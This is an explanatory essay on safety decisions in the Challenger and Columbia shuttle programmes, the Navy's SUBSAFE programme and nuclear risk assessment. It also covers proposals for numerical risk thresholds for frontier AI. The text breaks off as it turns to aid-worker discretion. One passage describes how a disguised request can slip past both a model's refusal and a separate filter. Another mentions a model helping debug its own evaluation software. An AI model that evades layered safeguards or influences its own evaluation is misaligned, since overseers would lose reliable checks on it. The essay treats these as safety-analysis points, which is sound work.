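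NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how well the rubber sprang back, and could only say that the cold was "away from goodness". Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice but wouldn't launch against it. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the shuttle might not fly until April under the rule.

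Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against the launch again. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, then said management had to decide. Robert Lund, the head of engineering, had presented the original recommendation, and Mason asked him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers reversed the recommendation. According to Boisjoly, no engineer had spoken in favour of launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

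Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that a booster was ready. That evening it had to prove that the booster was not ready, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Nobody could have met that standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out at a hearing that five of the joints held, so any proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

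Because Hardy wouldn't overrule the contractor, Thiokol could in practice have stopped the launch by repeating its advice, but its engineers had no such authority. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers gave way to please a major customer. The officials with the final say never heard about the argument, because Mulloy considered it settled at his level. The launch director testified that he wouldn't have launched below 53°F if he had known about it. The commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

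The engineers had some useful numbers, but the people on the call never put them together. They looked only at flights with damaged seals, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage. Three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above had damage in the type of joint that failed on Challenger, compared with all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. This calculation couldn't predict what would happen near freezing, far colder than any previous launch, but it would have countered the claim that temperature didn't matter. It was reasonable of NASA to ask for data, but it was a mistake to treat a lack of proof that the launch was dangerous as a reason to go ahead.

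### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, compared what people at NASA believed about the chance of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and managers at 1 in 100,000, which would mean launching every day for almost 300 years and expecting one loss. For a failure of the main engines alone, he collected four estimates:

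| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The disagreement was therefore not simply between engineers and managers, since the manufacturer's own engineers were also very optimistic.

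NASA officials said they relied on engineering judgment rather than numerical probability for crewed flights. Feynman asked why, in that case, management's figure of 1 in 100,000 was so far from the engineers' judgment. The figure was based on neither failure data nor the engineers' views, although it looked like a measurement. A range safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might bring the rate for a single booster rocket below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost the shuttle on two of them, or about 1 in 68.

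Managers also took earlier successful flights as evidence of safety. But even if each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, NASA would have had a 79% chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger accident without one.

### How the engineers had come to accept damage

According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the commission decided that the managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and that they failed to tell senior officials or act promptly. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the engineers had themselves repeatedly judged damaged seals acceptable, and that nobody had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She called the process normalisation of deviance, in which people accept one departure from what they expected,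 then a slightly larger one, until the departures seem normal. Her findings complicate the lesson people usually draw from the disaster, that organisations should listen to their engineers.

The Rogers Commission documented much of this process. The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Engineers then calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and a test showed that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. This result became the argument for flying with erosion, although the margin was only about 5%. Later tests raised the tolerable erosion to 0.125 inches. Managers came to describe the seals as having a generous safety factor. Feynman thought this misused the term. He wrote that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge does not have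 a safety factor of three, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack.

A safety check probably made the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the rings to check for leaks, and in 1984 they raised the pressure. The air seems to have blown holes in the protective putty that later let hot gas reach the seal. The joints between segments were damaged on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights after the change.

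NASA also had a formal threshold. In July 1985, after gas had burned past a main seal and damaged its backup, Marshall imposed a launch constraint, which should have blocked further flights until someone resolved the problem. Mulloy waived it six times in a row. That December, Marshall's engineering director wanted to close problems that had been open for six months or more, and Thiokol asked to close the seal erosion problem without having fixed it. When the commission asked why, the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's tracking system then listed the problem as closed, so it didn't come up as an open constraint in the review before Challenger's launch.

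Boisjoly's evidence supports Vaughan. One of the charts he presented that night set out why Thiokol had kept flying despite the damage, and he told the commission that test results had given him a "comfort basis" for normal conditions. He objected to launching in extreme cold, not to launching with seals that sometimes burned. But some engineers had resisted. Memos from Marshall in 1978 and 1979 called for changes to the joint, and the second described Thiokol's defence of the design as "completely unacceptable". Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, thought the company should stop shipping boosters until it had fixed the problem, but admitted he hadn't told the right people. Vaughan's account explains why most people went along, but it doesn't explain why the dissenters' warnings had so little effect.

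This history gives mixed evidence on whether rules or judgment work better. A strict rule that no hot gas may touch a seal would have grounded the shuttle in 1981, whereas experts gradually loosened their standards over four years before managers overruled them. However, a rule helps only if people can't gradually redefine it. Feynman found that NASA had loosened its rules for engine parts in the same way. At first, NASA let a part fly for half as long as two samples had run without failing. When blades in a fuel pump cracked, NASA set their limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had first found cracks, and counted only a completely broken blade as a failure.

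*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 forum post, argues that a similar pattern exists at AI companies, where each release without a catastrophe makes it easier to accept weak testing before the next one. Its main example is that Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to help debug the software for evaluating that same model, and described this as a risk it was monitoring. The comparison is a useful warning, but not evidence that judgment at AI companies has drifted in this way. The post also repeats the simpler story that managers overruled engineers. It idealises Apollo by claiming that NASA never changed a milestone because of schedule pressure, but NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon in 1968 partly because the lunar lander that the mission was meant to test was late.

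### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after lift-off, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The design requirements didn't allow foam to break off, but it had done so on most earlier flights, and engineers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

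The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes intense schedule pressure from an "artificial requirement" to deliver Node 2, a connecting module, to the International Space Station on a flight set for 19 February 2004. The station was far over budget, and NASA wanted to prove to the White House and Congress that it could keep a promise. Managers received a screen saver that counted down the days to the launch. The target also affected every earlier flight, since each had to leave on time for Node 2 to do so. The shuttle programme's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade.

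In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had struck a booster. Managers let the next two flights go ahead before the investigation was complete, and the second was Columbia's final flight. The board suspected that the Node 2 date had influenced this decision and the handling of the strike on Columbia, but it couldn't establish how much. NASA had already tolerated foam loss for two decades before the date was set.

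Engineers saw the strike on film the day after the launch and wanted military cameras to photograph the wing in orbit. NASA staff made three separate requests for images. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked who required them, found no formal requirement and had NASA withdraw its request to the Defense Department. The engineers assessing the damage then had to show that images were essential, which they couldn't do without knowing how bad the damage was. They relied instead on a computer model that its developers had tested only on debris hundreds of times smaller. The board concluded that, as with Challenger, people who were worried had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

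Pictures would have required few resources and might have saved the crew. At the board's request, NASA studied what it could have done if it had found the hole early, and concluded that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been risky but feasible.

NASA had promised after Challenger to prevent this kind of failure. The Rogers Commission had recommended a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA didn't give it that authority. NASA told the board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". In the report chapter *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, the board wrote that this didn't reflect reality and that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence. Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the board's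 chairman, Hal Gehman, blamed the loss of NASA's "system of checks and balances".

### Letting decisions move to whoever knows most

The board also looked for organisations that managed dangerous technology well. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had been studying such places since the mid-1980s and called them high-reliability organisations. Their cases included air traffic control, an electricity company with a nuclear plant and two US aircraft carriers.

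An aircraft carrier has a strict hierarchy, but when jets are landing about once a minute, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the immediate problem. Even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. In one well-known case, a seaman on the USS Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where it could have wrecked an engine. The planes in the air were sent to land ashore while the crew searched for it. The next day the seaman received a formal commendation, which showed the rest of the crew that they could safely report mistakes.

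Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe brought these ideas to business readers in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). They called moving decisions to the people who know most about a problem "deference to expertise", and listed it with four other habits, including a preoccupation with small failures. They thought a near miss showed that something was wrong with the system, but people at NASA saw seals that had eroded without failing as a sign that the system could cope.

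Deferring to expertise takes more than a willingness to listen. When Hardy said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, he deferred to the organisation that knew the boosters best, but within Thiokol the decision passed from the engineers to four managers.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that failures combine in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. His reason was that complexity calls for discretion on the spot, while tight coupling calls for central control and rehearsed responses, and an organisation can't fully have both.

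The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The United States had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, which looked like high reliability, but Sagan found many close calls in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder on a fence, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms at other bases. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots were preparing to take off in nuclear-armed fighters when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan also found that people who feared blame had reasons to hide or explain away such incidents, so their organisations learned less from them than high reliability theory predicts.

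The Berkeley group also chose organisations with good records and didn't compare them with similar ones that had failed, so it's hard to tell which habits made them safe. Explaining safety by culture is difficult too, and La Porte himself called organisational culture a "slippery concept", according to *NASA Cultures*, a section of a NASA history volume. A carrier's crew also handles thousands of landings a year and soon finds out whose judgment is good, whereas NASA had only 24 shuttle flights to learn from before Challenger.

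### SUBSAFE

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a pipe joint had probably burst and let in seawater. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the shipyard had tested 145 of Thresher's roughly 3,000 brazed joints before the dive and found about 14% of them below standard. If the untested joints were similar, more than 400 of the 3,000 were below standard. The Navy had a good indicator, but nobody was required to keep the submarine in port because of the result.

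Within months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that made such results binding. It covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine or let it recover from flooding, and it sets requirements for their design, materials, construction and testing. The Navy must certify that a submarine meets these requirements before it can dive without restrictions.

Certification depends on what the programme calls objective quality evidence, a record of observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. A perfectly welded part doesn't pass if the record of its steel is missing. Anyone who later opens a certified system has to document the work and prove again that the system meets the requirements. The evidence can be qualitative, but a lack of past problems isn't enough. Had NASA applied such a standard to Challenger, Thiokol would have needed evidence that the seals worked near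 freezing, even without evidence from Boisjoly that they didn't.

SUBSAFE also divides authority among three groups. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule. A separate technical authority sets the requirements and decides whether to allow departures from them. A safety and quality assurance group checks compliance. The manager can choose the cheapest option that the technical authority finds acceptable, but can't declare an option acceptable. SUBSAFE therefore still relies on expert discretion, but gives it to people who aren't responsible for meeting the schedule.

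SUBSAFE has a strong record. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one at sea, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which wasn't SUBSAFE-certified. At the earlier rate it would have lost about 20. SUBSAFE doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the earlier period includes primitive boats from the 1910s and 1920s, and designs and training improved in other ways. The Navy also knows exactly how much pressure seawater exerts at a given depth, so it can write requirements that are both strict and correct. NASA understood much less about how the shuttle's foam broke off.

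The Columbia board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements and all waivers, receive its own funding from headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set one up but soon handed the authority's powers to the engineering departments at the agency's centres. This arrangement kept the authority separate from the shuttle programme but not from the rest of NASA.

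A launch in July 2006 tested the new arrangements. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against flying Discovery until the agency had fixed another source of loose foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and the flight went well. The experts lost the argument, as they had in 1986, but this time they put their objections in writing and the person with the final say heard them. They didn't appeal, because they thought the danger was mainly to the vehicle. If foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait on the space station for a rescue.

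### A limit on the chance of losing a crew

When NASA later hired companies to fly astronauts to the space station, it did set a limit of 1 in 270 on the estimated risk of the crew dying during a mission of up to 210 days. Engineers estimate this risk with probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the chances of many individual failures into one figure. Before SpaceX's Crew Dragon first carried astronauts in May 2020, NASA estimated the risk at 1 in 276.

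The difference between 270 and 276 means very little. By the 3/n rule, NASA would need about 800 flights without a loss to confirm the limit from experience. The estimates can also be badly wrong. When NASA reassessed the shuttle's history using what it had since learned, it put the risk at about 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. Even the engineers Feynman sided with against management were probably too optimistic about the shuttle of their own time.

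The limit has been more useful in design. The calculations showed that tiny pieces of debris and meteoroids hitting a docked spacecraft were among the biggest dangers, so the companies knew where better shielding would help most. NASA also doesn't rely on the number alone. A spacecraft has to meet separate requirements, for example that a single failure should not kill the crew and that astronauts can escape a failing rocket. Engineering, safety and medical authorities outside the programme review the evidence before NASA certifies a vehicle. NASA can also grant exceptions to the numerical limit.

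Boeing's Starliner showed how NASA decides when it can't quantify a risk. On its first flight with astronauts, in June 2024, the capsule leaked helium and several thrusters failed on the way to the International Space Station. Boeing argued from its tests that the two astronauts could safely return in it, but NASA's engineers couldn't predict how the thrusters would behave on the way down. In August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. Bill Nelson, the administrator, recalled the two lost shuttles when he announced the decision. Starliner landed without serious trouble, and the astronauts stayed on the station until a Crew Dragon brought them back in March 2025.

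## Nuclear power's numerical safety goals and proposals to copy them for AI

NASA's limit of 1 in 270 depends on a method that the nuclear industry was the first to use on a large scale, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). Reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their likelihood from past accidents, so they use the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators instead. Some researchers want AI companies to make similar estimates and compare them with a fixed limit on the chance of catastrophe. American regulators have had such limits for reactors for 40 years, but they don't base decisions on the estimate alone.

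### A small fault tree

A reactor's fuel stays hot after shutdown, so the plant needs electricity to pump cooling water. If the outside supply fails, emergency diesel generators take over. Imagine a plant with two generators, either of which is enough. Engineers draw a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it:

- **One generator fails** if it doesn't start (1%) or stops while running (1%). Either is enough, so this is an OR gate: 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 2%.
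- **Both generators fail** only if the first and the second do, which is an AND gate: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.
- **The plant loses all power** if this happens when the outside supply is down, which occurs about once in 20 years: 0.05 × 0.0004 = 0.00002 a year.
- **The fuel overheats** if staff can't restore power in time, say in one case in ten: 0.000002 a year, or once in 500,000 years.

A full assessment adds up thousands of such sequences, including those started by burst pipes, fires and earthquakes. The first level estimates how often the reactor core would be damaged, the second how often radioactive material would escape, and the third how the release would affect people and the environment. The failure rates come from operating records, component tests and expert judgment.

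Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 assumes that the generators fail independently. If a mechanic has fitted the same faulty part to both, they may fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose 5% of generator failures affect both. The chance of losing both is then about 0.0014, more than three times the 0.0004 for independent failures. Adding two more generators would reduce the chance of losing them all to about 1 in 6 million if they failed independently, but the chance can't fall below 1 in 1,000 if the shared fault affects all four.

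### The safety goals of 1986

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two numerical safety objectives in 1986. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the first objective allowed an annual risk of 5 in 10 million.

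The Commission had to decide how much extra risk people near a plant should bear, and no calculation could show that 0.1% was right. Many in the industry argued for 1% and thought 0.1% would be hard to achieve.

Estimating deaths is also difficult, because it requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and how many people live nearby. The NRC therefore uses two simpler limits, which EPRI's *Insights on Risk Margins at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) says regulators derived with a margin to the actual goals:

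- **Core damage:** less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year.
- **Large early release:** less than 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year. This means a large escape of radioactive material before people nearby can get away.

NRC staff later checked the second limit, 1 in 100,000, using an estimate that a large early release would give someone within a mile of the plant a 3% chance of prompt death. Multiplying the two gives 3 in 10 million, below the 5 in 10 million that the goal allows.

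### How the numbers enter a decision

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals in a policy statement, not a regulation, so a plant doesn't break the law by exceeding them. The NRC mainly uses the goals to decide whether new requirements are worthwhile and whether plants may change existing ones. Under its Regulatory Guide 1.174, it sorts requests for changes by how much they would increase the estimated frequency of core damage.

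| Increase per reactor per year | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | The NRC will consider the request |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | The NRC will consider it if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | The NRC will not normally consider it |

Suppose the plant with two generators is allowed to run for three days while one is repaired, and its operator asks to extend the limit to 14 days. During the repair, the chance of losing emergency power is 2%, and the frequency of core damage rises to about 1 in 10,000 a year. Using the extra 11 days once a year would add about 3 in a million to the plant's annual risk of core damage, which puts the request in the middle row.

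This only gets the request considered. Under the same guide, the plant must still meet existing regulations, keep adequate safety margins, preserve defence in depth and monitor the effects of the change. Defence in depth means several barriers, so that no single failure causes a disaster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists three around the fuel: sealed metal cladding, a steel cooling system and a containment building. Under NRC staff guidance, a plant should also have an additional power source for a repair lasting up to 14 days, even if the estimated risk is small without one.

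The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this approach risk-informed rather than risk-based because the risk estimate is one consideration among several. The NRC explicitly treats defence in depth as a response to uncertainty. If the fault tree omits something, a barrier that seemed unnecessary in the calculation may still stop the accident. The plant must also show that its risk assessment is good enough for the decision, partly by having independent specialists review it.

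### Indicators and inspectors

The NRC has used the Reactor Oversight Process for everyday supervision since 2000. Every quarter, plants report performance indicators such as the number of unplanned shutdowns and safety system failures. Each indicator is rated green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern. For example, the shutdown indicator turns white if a reactor has more than three unplanned shutdowns in 7,000 hours of operation.

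NRC inspectors based at the plant look for problems that the indicators miss. If they find a valve left in the wrong position, analysts estimate how much it increased the risk of core damage and give the finding a colour on the same scale as the indicators. The worst combinations of colours lead to more inspections and eventually a shutdown. The indicators therefore work partly as thresholds, because a bad result triggers action, but a good result doesn't stop inspectors from raising a concern. Some in the industry worried that counting manual shutdowns would make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should.

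This combination can also fail, as it did at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The plant's indicators had been green, and inspectors had missed the corrosion. NRC staff had considered ordering a shutdown for inspection by the end of 2001, but let the plant run until February 2002, partly because of a risk estimate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, later criticised both the estimate and how the NRC used it.

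### How wrong the estimates can be

Experts disputed the numbers from the beginning. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first full assessment of this kind. It put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked in its summary how anyone could know that the study had included all accidents.

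A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its overall risk estimate. The group couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but it praised the method and wanted the NRC to use it more. In January 1979 the NRC stopped relying on the estimate. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small leak that its operators misunderstood. The study had found that small leaks and human error were more dangerous than the large pipe breaks that worried regulators most. It was therefore useful for finding weak points, even though its overall estimate was unreliable.

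Risk estimates for individual plants also varied suspiciously. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and operator. Watts Bar's estimated accident risk was originally about 13 times higher, but only twice as high after recalculation. Such changes make it hard to trust an estimate that falls just above or below a limit.

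Common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems, are a persistent weakness. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to cables, disabling several systems that were supposed to back each other up. At Fukushima in March 2011, the tsunami knocked out all but one of the site's 13 emergency diesel generators, and three reactors melted down. Japanese assessments had concentrated on failures inside the plant and left out tsunami flooding.

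Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), writing for the NRC, considered whether accidents like Fukushima undermine the method. They describe it as depending on a model of the system, so a hazard missing from the model adds nothing to the estimate, however likely that hazard is.

The worldwide accident record provides a rough check on these frequencies. By 2011 commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with three major core-damage accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the true frequency had been 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 18%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about 1 in 2,000. The record is therefore compatible with the NRC's limit but not with the much lower frequencies calculated for many plants, although it mixes very different designs and countries.

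After Fukushima, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered every American plant to prepare portable pumps and generators for a long loss of power, regardless of the plant's own assessment. The accident also exposed a gap in the NRC's safety goals. Radiation killed nobody promptly, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The NRC acknowledges that its goals don't address environmental considerations, so they don't count contaminated land as a harm.

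### Risk thresholds for AI

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) made an early proposal to use such limits for AI. They distinguish a capability threshold, which concerns what a model can do, from a risk threshold, which concerns how likely and how severe harm is. As a risk threshold, for instance, a company might decide that its model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the annual chance of a cyberattack causing a certain amount of damage.

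A company can use a risk threshold directly, by comparing it with an estimate of a new model's risk when deciding whether to release the model. It can also use the threshold indirectly, to set capability thresholds. The company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then models how a capability could lead to harm, and sets the capability threshold at the level where the risk would become too high. Koessler and colleagues prefer the indirect use for now, because companies can test capabilities much more reliably than they can estimate risks.

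Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, just before a launch, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But the company may then face pressure to lower its risk estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies ask separate assessors to estimate each step towards a biological weapon, so that nobody can easily steer the overall estimate. They also recommend that, until estimates improve, companies use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, much as the NRC does.

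Other industries don't provide an obvious number to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, acceptable annual risks in different industries and countries range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. A limit on the extra risk from one AI model also needs a baseline. If every company includes its competitors' expected models in the baseline, each can justify recklessness by pointing to the others.

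*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) develops the idea by starting with an overall risk tolerance and translating it into measurable indicators of danger and targets for safeguards. Companies have hardly begun to do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Amazon's framework 7% on setting a risk tolerance because the framework defined one only implicitly. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the NRC's limit of 1 in 10,000 as a model for an AI project, but concedes that developers may be unable to make a watertight safety case for a very advanced model before training it.

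The strongest objection to the proposal is about who chooses the number. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that experts should estimate risks and democratic institutions should decide which are acceptable. They accuse AI companies and safety organisations of taking over that decision, and of using speculative existential risks and a supposed arms race with China to justify lower standards, especially for military AI. Their account of nuclear history is somewhat generous, since appointed commissioners set the goals and industry lobbied over them. But the Commission consulted the public and didn't profit from approving a reactor, whereas an AI company that sets its own risk threshold has a direct financial interest in the result.

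### An attempt to calculate the numbers

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common minimum thresholds for all AI companies. For misuse, they multiply the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from a success, then compare the total with and without AI. They calculate the chance of success with AND and OR gates, as in a fault tree. An attacker must complete every stage (AND) but can, for example, break in through either a phishing email or a software flaw (OR).

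For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. To bring that increase below $1 billion, a company would have to cut dangerous access to about 1.5% of what it would be under public access.

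The calculation is less precise than it looks because Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves, as they acknowledge. About 73% of the extra harm comes from phishing and other common crimes, and the main estimate assumes that AI doesn't help defenders at all. They take the $1 billion figure from California's SB 53, where it refers to damage from a single incident, and compare it with a year's total damage from mostly small incidents. They are most confident that the extra harm from public access would exceed $1 billion, which holds across their whole range for cybercrime costs. However, that range doesn't reflect the uncertainty in their other assumptions.

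The proposal would require stronger safeguards once a model could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, using a fixed amount of computing. This threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten, so these frontier models had passed the threshold three months before the proposal appeared.

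Anterola and colleagues would act only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the matter. But with the interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so the rule doesn't prevent this. The test can also miss a dangerous model, because one that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts.

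For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a number. Existing tests mostly measure whether a model can provide information, but some of the hardest stages require materials and laboratory skill, and nobody has good measurements of how difficult those stages are. If they remain very difficult, even a lot of help with information may barely increase the chance of success.

When data are missing, researchers turn to expert opinion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study involving 272 experts, the panel estimated that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome within five years. A reactor at the NRC's core-damage limit has a 0.05% chance of core damage over the same period. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the study's examples of a catastrophe included a loss of more than $100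 billion, which is only a fifth of the estimated annual cost of cybercrime.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a rapid AI takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40%. Both figures are judgments made for a worked example, without failure data to support them. A regulator who believed them would conclude that a 1-in-10,000 limit rules out development, while one who trusted a company's lower estimate might see no problem.

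### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union has already included some of these ideas in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, guidance finished in July 2025 on how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may choose another way to comply, and enforcement of the rules was to begin on 2 August 2026.

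A company that signs the *Code of Practice* (2025) must decide in advance how it will judge whether each serious risk is acceptable, mainly by defining risk tiers. According to the text quoted by METR, these tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, although the company may also use estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so the company has to plan for a more dangerous model before it has one. When applying the tiers, it must leave a safety margin for uncertainty in its tests and safeguards. Under Commitment 4, it then uses the result to decide whether to develop, release or use the model.

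The main difference from the NRC's goals is that the Code doesn't set a maximum probability of harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose the acceptable level themselves but can't easily change it just before a launch. A company could follow the Code's procedure carefully and still choose a lenient tier, although it has to justify its choice. xAI's benchmark limits show why that justification matters, since a measurable limit can still be a poor measure of the risk.

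### Whether the nuclear conditions hold for AI

A nuclear plant consists of parts with known functions, and engineers can test a pump separately, but an AI model has no comparable parts. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), two of the main obstacles to using probabilistic risk assessment for AI are that it is difficult to understand how models work and that models can adapt to new situations.

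The safeguards around a model are more like a nuclear plant, because a company can measure how often each one fails. If the model fails to refuse 1% of dangerous requests, a separate filter misses 1%, and the failures are independent, 1 dangerous request in 10,000 gets through. But a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the filter, especially if the company built both in similar ways. If that happens with a tenth of the requests that get past the model, and the filter misses 1% of the rest, about 1 in 900 gets through. The company should therefore test its safeguards together as well as separately.

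Failure data are scarce for the worst outcomes, and the nuclear approach is weakest where AI companies would most like to use it. Unlike equipment failures, attacks can be timed to do the most damage. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1986 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and it handles sabotage through security requirements instead. Biological attacks and cyberattacks, which are central to most AI safety frameworks, are also deliberate. A success rate measured for ordinary attackers can become useless as soon as someone shares a better method.

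AI models also change much faster than reactor designs. American reactors run for decades, so evidence from one year still applies in the next. Anthropic's best model in February 2026 failed all ten attempts at the simulated network attack, while a new model in April succeeded in six in ten. An estimate based on the February model would have been badly out of date within two months. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, which would help, but companies would have to work out which data still apply to each new model.

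The NRC has inspectors inside every plant and can order a reactor to shut down. Anterola and colleagues say that outsiders could already partly verify their cyber threshold, but that no regulator has the power to enforce a common threshold across companies. Introducing inspection, independent barriers and safety margins is easier than producing a credible estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and can be done without one. The NRC required all three when its own estimates were, in the words of an early text, "not yet sufficiently precise to be relied on except to supplement" its other methods.

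## Studies of discretion among aid workers, civil servants and hiring managers

Nuclear regulators rely on the judgment of engineers and inspectors where risk estimates are weak, but accidents are too rare to show how good that judgment is. In more ordinary work, researchers can count how often judgment succeeds. Studies of aid projects and government offices mostly favour giving staff more freedom, while studies of hiring and medical diagnosis mostly favour using a test score or formula.

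### Aid projects and the freedom of field staff

Aid agencies work in dozens of countries, and their headquarters can't see most of what happens there. Some agencies steer projects from the top by setting targets and demanding reports. Others let staff in the country change a project as they see fit, which the political scientist Dan Honig calls navigation by judgment. In *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, Honig (2018) studied 9,312 projects that nine agencies ran in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013.

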